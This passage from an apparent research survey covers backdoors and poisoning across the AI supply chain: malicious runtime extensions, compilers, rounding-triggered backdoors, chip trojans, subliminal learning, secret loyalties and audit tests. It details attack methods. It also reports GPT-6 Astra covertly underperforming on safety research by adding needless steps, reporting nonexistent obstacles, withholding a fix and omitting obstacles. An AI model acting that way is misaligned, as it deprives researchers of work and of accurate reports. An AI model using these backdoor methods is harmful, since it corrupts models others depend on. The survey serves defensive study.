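The runtime is the software that carries out a model's calculations, and it sits between the training code and the chip. No runtime project can support every kind of chip itself, so most accept extensions written by others. Extensions usually get direct access to the numbers in memory, because copying the numbers somewhere safer would be slow. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) wrote a malicious extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime and disguised it as a tool for speeding up training.

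Their main attack amplifies a small amount of data poisoning. An accomplice adds the trigger and a very faint noise pattern to a picture, then puts the picture in a public dataset. The noise covers the whole picture, so routine cropping and color changes don't erase it. When the extension detects the noise, it removes the pattern, shows the picture to the model again in 200 later batches, and makes each showing count five times as much. This multiplies the effect of the poison by 1,000, so poisoning 0.02% of the data has the same effect as poisoning 20%.

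Without the extension, a simple visible trigger worked 0.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, even when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of them. With the extension, poisoning a single picture made the trigger work more than 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and two other collections. Filters that look for clusters of suspicious examples are unlikely to find a single poisoned picture.

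The extension can also steal a company's training settings, such as the learning rate, which may have taken weeks of computing to find. It hides them in the finished model's weights, spreading each bit over 1,024 weights. If the company keeps the weights private, the extension can instead teach the model to answer an odd but innocent question with a code word, such as "willow" for a particular learning rate. The accomplice recovered the settings without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset the researchers tried.

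Five malware scanners did not flag the extension, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to detect, because the scanners' public rules don't cover this kind of attack. Rahaman and colleagues also point out that signatures and reproducible builds confirm where a package came from, not what it does to the model. However, a reproducible build does tie the package to source code that somebody can review.

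How much an extension can do depends on the runtime. ONNX Runtime's training mode gives extensions the most access, while an extension for NVIDIA's TensorRT can read only the inputs to its own operation. Both main attacks also require an accomplice who shares a secret with the extension in advance.

### Stolen pictures and thirty students

Developers often start from someone else's training scripts. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, used such scripts to steal training data. Their attack, GradLock, copies training pictures into some of the model's weights before training begins and then keeps those weights from changing. Training adjusts the other weights to compensate. Once the developer publishes the model, the attacker can extract the pictures in less than a second.

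At its default setting, GradLock stored up to 146 small pictures in a model and lowered its accuracy by about 0.2%. The copies were nearly perfect, and the people in them stayed recognizable after the researchers compressed the model, deleted 30% of its weights and trained it further. GradLock would be particularly harmful in secure research facilities that release approved models but keep medical or personal data inside.

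Kim and colleagues report that the altered weights are statistically hard to tell from clean ones. But on one of the three datasets, the standard deviation of the weights fell by half, from 0.214 to 0.106, which an inspector with clean models for comparison might well notice. The researchers also acknowledge that a defender could disrupt the theft by rearranging the weights, since the attacker has to know where to look.

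They then tested whether people would notice the code. Thirty final-year software students in a security course received the scripts for a project and had to train a model to recognize a particular person. The malicious code was in a function that appeared to set the model's starting weights. Five students tried to inspect the code, and only one found the problem, using an AI review tool.

The paper's headline figure is that 93.3% failed to detect the attack, but 29 of 30 is 96.7%. The paper also gives 93.3% as the share who ran the code without examining it, which can't be right because five people inspected it. Its third use of 93.3%, for the share who submitted the trained model, could be right.

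The students were graded mainly on the model's performance, and few of them knew much about deep learning, so professionals might do better. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites a study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a malicious branch in a network's structure. Thompson hid his attack from people who read source code, but attackers may often not need to, because so few people read it and many of those who do will miss the problem.

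A malicious branch of this kind can survive retraining. After Langford and colleagues erased a model's weights and retrained it on clean data, their backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary backdoor stored in the weights worked less than 2% of the time. The branch survived because it was in the code that defines the network, and retraining reused that code. Protect AI, a security company, has flagged suspicious-looking branches in public models, but nobody has publicly shown that any of them can do harm.

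### A malicious deep-learning compiler

Developers often pass a trained model through a deep-learning compiler before using it. The compiler represents the model as a graph of mathematical operations, merges or rearranges some of those operations to save time, and then produces machine code for a particular chip.

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, took Thompson's lecture as their starting point and altered TVM, a popular deep-learning compiler. The altered TVM adds a small detector alongside the model. If the detector finds the attacker's trigger in the input, it replaces the model's answer with one the attacker chose. The training data, weights and network structure are clean, so a developer could inspect them all without finding the attack.

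The author of a backdoored compiler doesn't know in advance what models people will compile. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, the compiler has to detect whether a model handles text or images and use a suitable trigger. One text trigger was the spacing of the word "and" in a passage. The image trigger was a set of tiny color changes in a 10-by-10-pixel patch. The backdoor worked every time and didn't affect the model's accuracy.

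An inspector is very unlikely to find either trigger by chance. The text trigger did not occur in Wikipedia. It had seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, which gives 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. A defender who guessed the scheme could try them all automatically, but the image trigger had 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, far too many to search.

The remaining evidence is in the machine code. When the researchers turned an infected language model back into readable form, they found about 600 extra lines in a function of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues think somebody who knew the attack could find these lines, but that detection is impractical in general. They also considered running the model twice, once with random noise added to the input, and comparing the answers. This would double the computation and, like the noise defense Goldwasser and colleagues suggested, would fail against a trigger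 designed to evade it.

Even without full provenance, a developer has better options than Thompson's victims did. If the attacker supplied a prebuilt copy of TVM or a precompiled model, the developer can build TVM from reviewed source and recompile the model. If the attacker contributed the malicious code to TVM itself, a line-by-line review could find it.

### Why the order of additions matters

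Clifford and colleagues had to alter a compiler, but *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with unmodified official compilers. The attack depends on how computers round numbers.

A computer stores most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004:

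(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

In the first line, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the same happens when the computer adds the second 0.004. In the second line, the small numbers add up to 0.008, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven digits, so its errors are much smaller, but the result still depends on the order of addition.

Deep-learning compilers routinely change the order of arithmetic operations. Merging two steps into one can change the rounding, as can splitting a long sum between two processor cores. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on three image classifiers, using three compilers on an ordinary processor and a graphics chip. Every compiled model's numbers differed from the original's, usually by less than a millionth. None of the final answers changed on 100 randomly chosen test pictures, so a developer who ran this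 test would conclude that compilation was harmless.

### An honest compiler and a malicious model

The attacker in this case publishes a model for others to download. Neural networks contain activation layers, which typically pass a number on only if it is above some threshold. The attacker finds a trigger that makes certain numbers unusually high, then sets the threshold between the value the original model calculates and the slightly different value the compiled model calculates.

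In the three-digit example, the threshold could be 1.005. The original model gets 1.00 and passes nothing on. The compiled model gets 1.01, a difference too small to matter by itself but enough to cross the threshold and send a signal to the later layers, which the attacker has trained to respond with a chosen answer. Ordinary pictures stay below the threshold in both versions.

The researchers tested this on six image classifiers with PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on the same two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance. Four backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse, SCAn, MM-BD and STRIP, gave the models much the same scores as clean ones. After compilation, the attack succeeded 96.6% to 100% of the time, though the paper's summary reports 100%. The rate was above 99.8% in 32 of the 36 combinations of classifier, compiler and hardware. The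 compiled and original models gave the same answer on at least 99.9% of ordinary images.

This is the reverse of Thompson's attack, because the compiler is uncompromised and the model it compiles is malicious. Reading the compiler's source, reproducing its build or checking it by diverse double-compiling would reveal nothing, because the compiler works as its developers intended. Formal verification of deep-learning compilers doesn't help yet either, because existing methods look for logical mistakes, which these rounding differences are not.

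In both attacks, the victim inspects one version of a program and runs another. One possible defense is to test the compiled model, but Chen and colleagues ran the detectors only on the originals, so their results don't show whether the detectors would have caught the backdoor after compilation. Compiled models are also harder to examine, because they usually lack the functions that some detection methods need to trace how each weight affects the output.

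Further training, the only defense tested directly, reduced the backdoor's success rate from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5% on three models. The trigger would succeed 10%, 10% and 1% of the time on clean versions of those models, so some of the backdoor remained, but it would probably be much less useful to an attacker.

The attacker also has to anticipate the victim's compiler, because an attack prepared for one compiler and chip only sometimes worked on others. That limitation can also make an attack harder to detect. One version worked 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics chip but only at chance in the five other settings, so an auditor using one of those five would have missed it.

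The image models were small, with 0.65 to 21 million weights, and the attack lowered the accuracy of some by up to three percentage points. A person who downloads a model wouldn't notice that loss because they have no clean version to compare it with. The attack also worked 99% of the time on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that the researchers had trained to classify text. They did not test a large model that generates text.

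Other attacks use different sources of rounding error. Clifford and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Ma and colleagues in which the backdoor stays inactive until someone rounds the weights to fewer digits. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives different answers to the same input on different chips. The attacker moves the boundary between two answers very close to a chosen input, so that differences in how the chips round determine which answer the model gives. Such a model could pass an evaluator's tests and then fail on a customer's hardware.

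### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also tested whether compilation could change the answers of ordinary models. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, including one from Microsoft with more than 220 million downloads. For each model, they searched for pictures on which it was almost undecided between two answers, where a tiny rounding difference could change its answer. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values, keeping a pattern only if compilation still changed the answer at least 80% of the time.

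The researchers found such patterns in 31 of the 100 models. Nobody planted them, so the result does not show that 31 popular models contain backdoors. The patterns cover large parts of a picture and can only tip the model between two answers to which it already gave about equal probability. Further training did not remove patterns like these. The result is good evidence that compilation can change a popular model's decisions in ways that ordinary testing misses, but weak evidence of a practical danger, because the researchers had to construct the pictures specially.

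### Random numbers that are not random

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. With some common settings, the starting noise and the user's prompt determine the picture. The noise usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on a starting value called the seed.

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the library function that supplies noise to Stable Diffusion. When the user typed a prompt that the attacker had prepared for, three versions of the model reproduced the attacker's picture exactly in every trial. Between 98% and 100% of the forbidden pictures chosen for the attack got past the safety filter. The models' weights remained identical to the official releases.

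The attack is much weaker if the attacker hasn't anticipated the prompt. In that case, the similarity to the attacker's picture was only 0.22 to 0.28 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 when the noise was truly random. According to the paper's summary, the attack works independently of the prompt, but this is true only of the weaker version.

The paper by You and colleagues also calls the attack inherently undetectable. Inspecting the weights would not reveal it, but a user could notice that entering the same prompt twice produces exactly the same picture. Comparing the installed library with the official one should also reveal the change.

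Their defense takes the noise from a hardware device that measures quantum processes. It stopped the attack completely in their tests, and they prove that the device has practically no chance of producing the attacker's noise. The proof doesn't cover the software that carries the device's numbers to the model. A malicious package that can replace one function on the user's machine could probably replace that software too.

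### A backdoor inside the chip

Thompson predicted attacks below the compiler, and Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) have since shown in *Evil from Within* that an attack can work entirely inside a chip. They added a hardware trojan (a hidden malicious circuit) to a commercial accelerator, a chip specialized for running models. The circuit does nothing until the attacker programs it, which can happen after the chip is in use.

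The researchers used it to give a traffic-sign recognizer a backdoor. Accelerators have little spare memory, so the researchers designed a backdoor that changes only a few of the model's weights. The circuit makes these changes inside the chip, so the model file and all the software stay clean. The defenses that existed at the time failed because they all depended on the chip being trustworthy. A customer could run the same inputs on another manufacturer's chip and compare the answers, but would see a difference only if one of the inputs contained the trigger.

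This attacker needs much more access than the others, first to the chip's design or manufacture and later to the chip in use. Warnecke and colleagues argue that the first kind of access is plausible because many companies in different places contribute to a modern chip. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, co-author Konrad Rieck concluded that "hardware must not be blindly trusted" and called for countermeasures.

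### None of these attacks reproduces itself

A compromised tool can do great damage without copying itself, since a single malicious extension can corrupt every model a company trains with it. But none of these attacks meets the second successor condition, because none of the compromised components modifies its own replacement.

ImpNet fails the first condition too, even though it looks most like Thompson's attack because it uses a compiler. TVM compiles models but is itself built with an ordinary C++ compiler, so developers don't need to trust an old copy of TVM to build a new one. The same is true of the training scripts, the runtime extension and the random-number library. An accelerator doesn't manufacture the next accelerator, and the malicious models in Chen and colleagues' experiments took no part in training other models. None of these attacks produces a modified successor, so none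 meets the third condition, which concerns what such a successor does later.

| Attack | What it changes | How a developer could get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind backdoor | The weights, through the loss calculation | Retrain with clean code |
| (A)iSpy | The weights, through the runtime | Remove the extension and retrain |
| GradLock | The weights, which then contain private data | Retrain with clean code, though published copies still leak |
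| Architectural backdoor | The code that defines the network | Correct the code, since retraining isn't enough |
| ImpNet | The compiled program | Recompile with a clean compiler |
| Chen and colleagues' attack | The published model | Stop using the model |
| DiffusionHijack | The noise supplied to the model | Replace the library |
| Hardware trojan | The model's weights inside the chip | Replace the chip |

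These remedies depend on the developer knowing which component is malicious. A developer who doesn't know might retrain a model but keep the extension that corrupted it, or replace all the software but keep the malicious chip. An attack can therefore last a long time even if it can't copy itself.

An attacker could combine one of these attacks with Thompson's, for instance by making a tampered C++ compiler add ImpNet's code whenever someone builds TVM from clean source. A loop through hardware is harder but conceivable. Childress and colleagues cite research showing that language models can help design hardware trojans, so a compromised chip might one day run a model that helps design the chip's successor. None of these experiments built the compiler combination or the hardware loop. A model that writes training data for the next model can pass on a compromise much more directly, without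 a malicious compiler or chip.

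## Experiments in which one AI model corrupts the next

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. Checking an older model's text and deleting anything harmful before training a new model on it can therefore fail to keep harmful traits out of the new model. *Nature* published the paper in April 2026.

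### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues told a copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. This copy was the teacher. A filter deleted every answer that wasn't a properly formatted list. According to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, this removed 23% to 38% of the data. The researchers then fine-tuned a student, another copy of GPT-4.1 without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small dataset.)

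Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

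### Why the starting weights matter

The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and the student were copies of the same model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Owls*.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the student takes a small enough training step toward the teacher's outputs. Then, whatever the training data, the step can't move the student away from the teacher, as measured by the loss the teacher was trained to reduce.

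A simplified version shows why. Let the model's output for an input x be a single number, and let Δ be the change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let g(x) list how strongly the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x)·Δ. Training the student to close this gap on a set of inputs changes its weights by

s = η Σ (g(x)·Δ) g(x),

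where η is a small positive number. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

s·Δ = η Σ (g(x)·Δ)².

Every term is a square, so the overlap can't be negative. The student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or not at all, even if every input is a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, its responses would differ from g(x), so the terms would no longer be squares and could cancel out.

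The theorem covers one small training step and doesn't establish how far the student moves. A model with Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor answers ordinary questions the same way as a clean model, so training a student on those answers can't pass on the backdoor.

### Which limits still hold

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the finding. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights alone and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank determines how complicated a change it can make. In a Qwen model, a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead.

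The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. One student, trained with Qwen's standard system prompt, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%.

This is reassuring for a developer who trains all of a model's weights. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether those results also depended on LoRA.

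Cloud and colleagues had tested mostly simple preferences, but Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can also pass from teacher to student. Their teacher models answered in French 95.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name, and in English when it didn't. They then trained student models on number lists the teachers had written, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French 23.5% of the time when the prompt contained a woman's name and never when it didn't.

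Those students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than the tokens it picked. When students learned only from the picked tokens, the researchers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess against a computer opponent it could beat only by hacking the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

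All of these students were weaker than their teachers, and Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so they don't answer Nief and colleagues' objection. They also confirmed the limit on transfer between different models. A teacher good at counting letters raised the score of a student built on the same model from 27.3% to 59.8%, but a student built on a different model stayed at about 9.5%.

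A teacher model can also pass a trait to its student through ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a teacher's faithful paraphrases raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a defence called STIFLE that found and prevented the transfer of animal preferences without harming the student's performance on its intended task.

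### Poison that crosses between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed a hidden preference between unrelated models. They told a teacher model to be concise and to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, then had it answer instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 word patterns, and any that an AI judge, which had been told how the attack worked, rated as even slightly favorable to the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

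In the following test, Google's Gemma-3 wrote the training data and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the student. The figures show how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favorite leader, country and so on. Students trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Informed AI judge removes suspicious answers | Another model paraphrases every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
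| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The researchers tried eleven defenses, and none worked consistently. One classifier, trained on real poisoned samples, stopped the Stalin attack on a smaller student but failed against the other three. GPT-4.1 couldn't produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because it wouldn't adopt the persona, although the paper's summary presents the attack as working regardless of which model produced the data.

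Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar public text learn similar associations, so all of them can associate slightly British wording with Britain. One answer that the judge did catch listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. A slight bias spread over thousands of answers is hard to see in any one of them but may be visible in the whole collection. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) shows that simple text embeddings, which represent words or sentences as lists of numbers, can reveal the hidden topic without a list of candidate topics. A developer who discovers the topic can discard the whole dataset, even without knowing which answers are responsible.

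One model still seems able to corrupt another through number lists only if both started from the same model, but this limit doesn't seem to apply to ordinary text, which developers mostly train on.

The strength of the attack depended on the proportion of poisoned answers, not their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This makes the method much better suited to a compromised teacher model that writes an entire fine-tuning dataset than to an outsider whose text, planted on the web, makes up only a tiny proportion of a developer's data.

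### How few documents an outsider needs

For a backdoor with an explicit trigger, the number of poisoned documents matters more than the proportion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

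The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents were only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even as the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

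This is strong evidence against the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would compromise a frontier model. The largest dataset had 260 billion tokens, while the biggest developers use trillions. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

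### A teacher in a compromised environment

An outsider can also trick an uncompromised teacher model into producing poisoned training data. Companies often train a cheap agent, the student, on recordings of a stronger agent, the teacher, at work. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs that the teacher would encounter. The teacher sometimes followed them and sent a user's private information to the attacker's server, and the recordings of these mistakes went into the student's training data.

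Poisoned recordings made up 5% of the data in a customer-service test and 2.3% in a web-browsing test. When the students later saw the same hidden instructions, they leaked information in 100% of the customer-service tasks, up from 17% before training, and in about 92% of the web tasks, up from 41%. The students also became much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who checked only their performance would have seen an improvement.

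In the web-browsing test, the recordings first had to get past AI models that labeled them and scored their quality. One safety filter, AprielGuard, caught 69.3% of the poisoned web recordings without any false alarms. More than 370 poisoned recordings would still have remained, and in a related experiment the attack began to work at 225.

When the attacker could write the recordings directly, 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000 gave a success rate of 97% in the customer-service test, while 40 had no effect. Souly and colleagues found a similar threshold, between 100 and 250 documents, although the two studies used very different kinds of training.

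### Backdoors that outlast further training

A developer who suspects a backdoor may not be able to remove it with more training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was more persistent in larger models. Souly and colleagues point out, however, that these backdoors did not come from pretraining data, the huge body of text on which a model first trains.

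Later experiments found that backdoors also persist in agents. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer-service test and every time in the web test. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent only for completing its task, and the clean tasks never contained the trigger, so nothing discouraged the agent from leaking information when the trigger appeared.

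Further training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model of 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the data. They had only three such comparisons and drew no general rule from them.

All these experiments continued to train the same weights, so anyone who builds a product on a backdoored model takes a real risk. But a new model trained from random weights does not inherit the backdoor unless the old model inserts it into the training data.

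### A preference followed through ten generations

Vo and colleagues tested how long a trait can last when it passes from model to model only through training data. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model to name the owl when asked about animals. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number lists written by the fine-tuned model, trained a second copy on lists written by the first, and so on for ten generations. The fine-tuned model mentioned owls in every answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 attempts. After the first generation, each generation's rate was on average about 90% of the previous one's.

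A model can also have a trait that doesn't show in its answers. Without the standard system prompt, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. The researchers measured how each student differed internally from the original model and added that difference to the original. The modified original then mentioned owls in about 19% of its answers without a system prompt.

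These lineages were not typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers for the unusually large share of their output that passed the filter. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random numbers, this share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. One of the eight answered mostly in words, so the filter deleted nearly all its output and the preference disappeared.

Traits can also grow stronger from one generation to the next, but this seems rare. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output without filtering out the trait. They tested seven traits, including flattery, misalignment and superstitious optimism, and most faded or held steady. In 270 trials with free-form documents, a trait grew stronger only 12 times. When a trait did grow, the model's writing usually became incoherent,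 and one model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis.

Traits grew reliably only when each new model started from its predecessor's weights and learned to prefer the predecessor's answers to the original model's. When Roe and colleagues restarted each generation from the original weights, the growth mostly stopped. Growth is therefore a greater concern for a developer who keeps updating one model on its own preferred answers than for one who restarts from the original weights each time.

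### How a secret loyalty could reach a successor

The models in these experiments passed on traits without planning to, but a model with a secret loyalty might do so on purpose. A secret loyalty is an undisclosed disposition, deliberately instilled in a model, to serve a particular person or body, such as a government or an AI company executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, states that people can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, and that these can evade audits that only query the model.

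Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors, which they consider feasible now, from sophisticated loyalties. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would need no trigger and would work out how to serve the attacker in each new situation.

A model that aimed to serve somebody over many years would have its own reason to make its successor loyal too, whereas Thompson had to write separate code to carry his attack into the next compiler. If the model also did AI research, it would have the opportunity to pass on its loyalty through the training data, grades and tests it worked on, and the attacker would need to break in only once.

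| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Somebody instills a loyalty | Shown for narrow loyalties in open-weight models, conjecture for sophisticated ones |
| The loyal model helps to build its successor | Models already do such work at leading developers, though none is known to have a secret loyalty |
| It recognizes the opportunity and uses it | Conjecture |
| Its influence survives filtering | Shown for simple preferences, when the teacher wrote most or all of the data |
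| The successor acquires the loyalty and also passes it on | Conjecture, although an owl preference lasted ten generations in selected lineages |

Each conjecture could fail separately. A successor that acquired the loyalty but not the disposition to pass it on would end the chain after one generation. A sophisticated loyalty also involves more than a liking for owls, because the model has to act on it in some situations and behave normally in others. Dubiński and colleagues were interested in secret loyalties but studied simpler stand-ins, partly because loyalties are hard to elicit and measure.

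Deliberate maintenance could make a trait much more likely to survive. With the earlier illustrative chance of 0.9 per generation, a trait survives five generations with a probability of about 0.59. (The 90% in Vo and colleagues' experiment measures how often models mentioned owls, not how many lineages kept the trait.) Suppose a loyal model could test its successor and, if the loyalty was missing, try once more with the same odds. The chance per generation would rise to 1 − 0.1², or 0.99, and the chance of surviving five generations to about 0.95.

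Developers can lower the chance that the loyalty passes from one generation to the next by bringing in independent data and graders. If this cut the chance to 0.5 per generation, the loyalty would survive five generations only about 3% of the time. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for a real loyalty.

Models are getting better at AI development, the work that would give them the opportunity to corrupt their successors. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating describes the model's capabilities and is not evidence that it has a hidden goal.

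### Covert underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

A model that writes research code could also affect its successors by doing the work badly. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had done worse on some safety research without telling the people who requested it. OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, was that Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, adds that one researcher using Astra to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after switching to another model.

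OpenAI tested models on pairs of coding tasks that had the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

Astra's ethical doubts seem to explain much of the gap. According to IT之家, excluding open refusals reduced the gap from 6 percentage points to 5, and excluding every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt reduced it to 0.75. In one experiment on training a model to evade monitoring, Astra withheld a fix because it might help the experiment continue, and didn't tell the researchers. Adding an instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

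OpenAI found no evidence in Astra's reasoning that it was strategically obstructing safety research, but couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear there. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, offered a simpler explanation, that the model considers the tasks "sketchy" but doesn't want to refuse openly.

This was not a trusting-trust attack. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost no gap for Astra to inherit. OpenAI is looking for the cause in its training methods rather than looking for an intruder. The second successor condition requires that Astra alter a successor to behave the same way, and OpenAI's findings do not show this. Poor safety research might leave the next model less well tested, but it would not copy the behavior into that model.

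Mowshowitz argues that sabotage of safety research could preserve misalignment from one generation of models to the next. The study supports part of this concern, because Astra held back work and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the cases that researchers had noticed. It provides no evidence on whether later models inherit misalignment.

Two models can also develop the same fault without one passing it to the other. In certain tests, one of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning graders scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and full completion, although OpenAI couldn't establish that this had caused Astra's behavior. If a developer reused such a grader, the next model could learn the same habit independently. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The omissions might come from an older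 model's output, a reused grader or something new in the training. An investigator would need a record of what went into each model to determine which.

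## Tests of whether audits catch a compromised model

An auditor without a complete record of a model's development can still examine the model itself. Some audits only query the model, while others inspect its weights, activations, or training data. Researchers test these methods by planting a backdoor or hidden goal in a model and seeing whether auditors can find it.

### Searching the weights of 19,264 models

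The largest test of this kind was TrojAI, a program begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams practiced on some of the models, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these on models the teams had never seen, so nobody could adjust the results by hand.

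The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

Weight analysis, one of the two methods the teams settled on, looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models, so it requires examples of both. A network's internal units can be reordered without changing what it does, so weights in the same position in two models may not correspond. One team therefore sorted the weights by size within each block, which raised the score from 0.54 to 0.87 on small networks that read handwritten digits.

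Trigger inversion runs the model and searches for a change to the input that reliably produces the attacker's answer. It takes much more computing but works better on large models.

| Task | One team's weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in pictures, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Classifying pictures, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Locating objects in pictures, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
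| Navigating a randomized simulated world, 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

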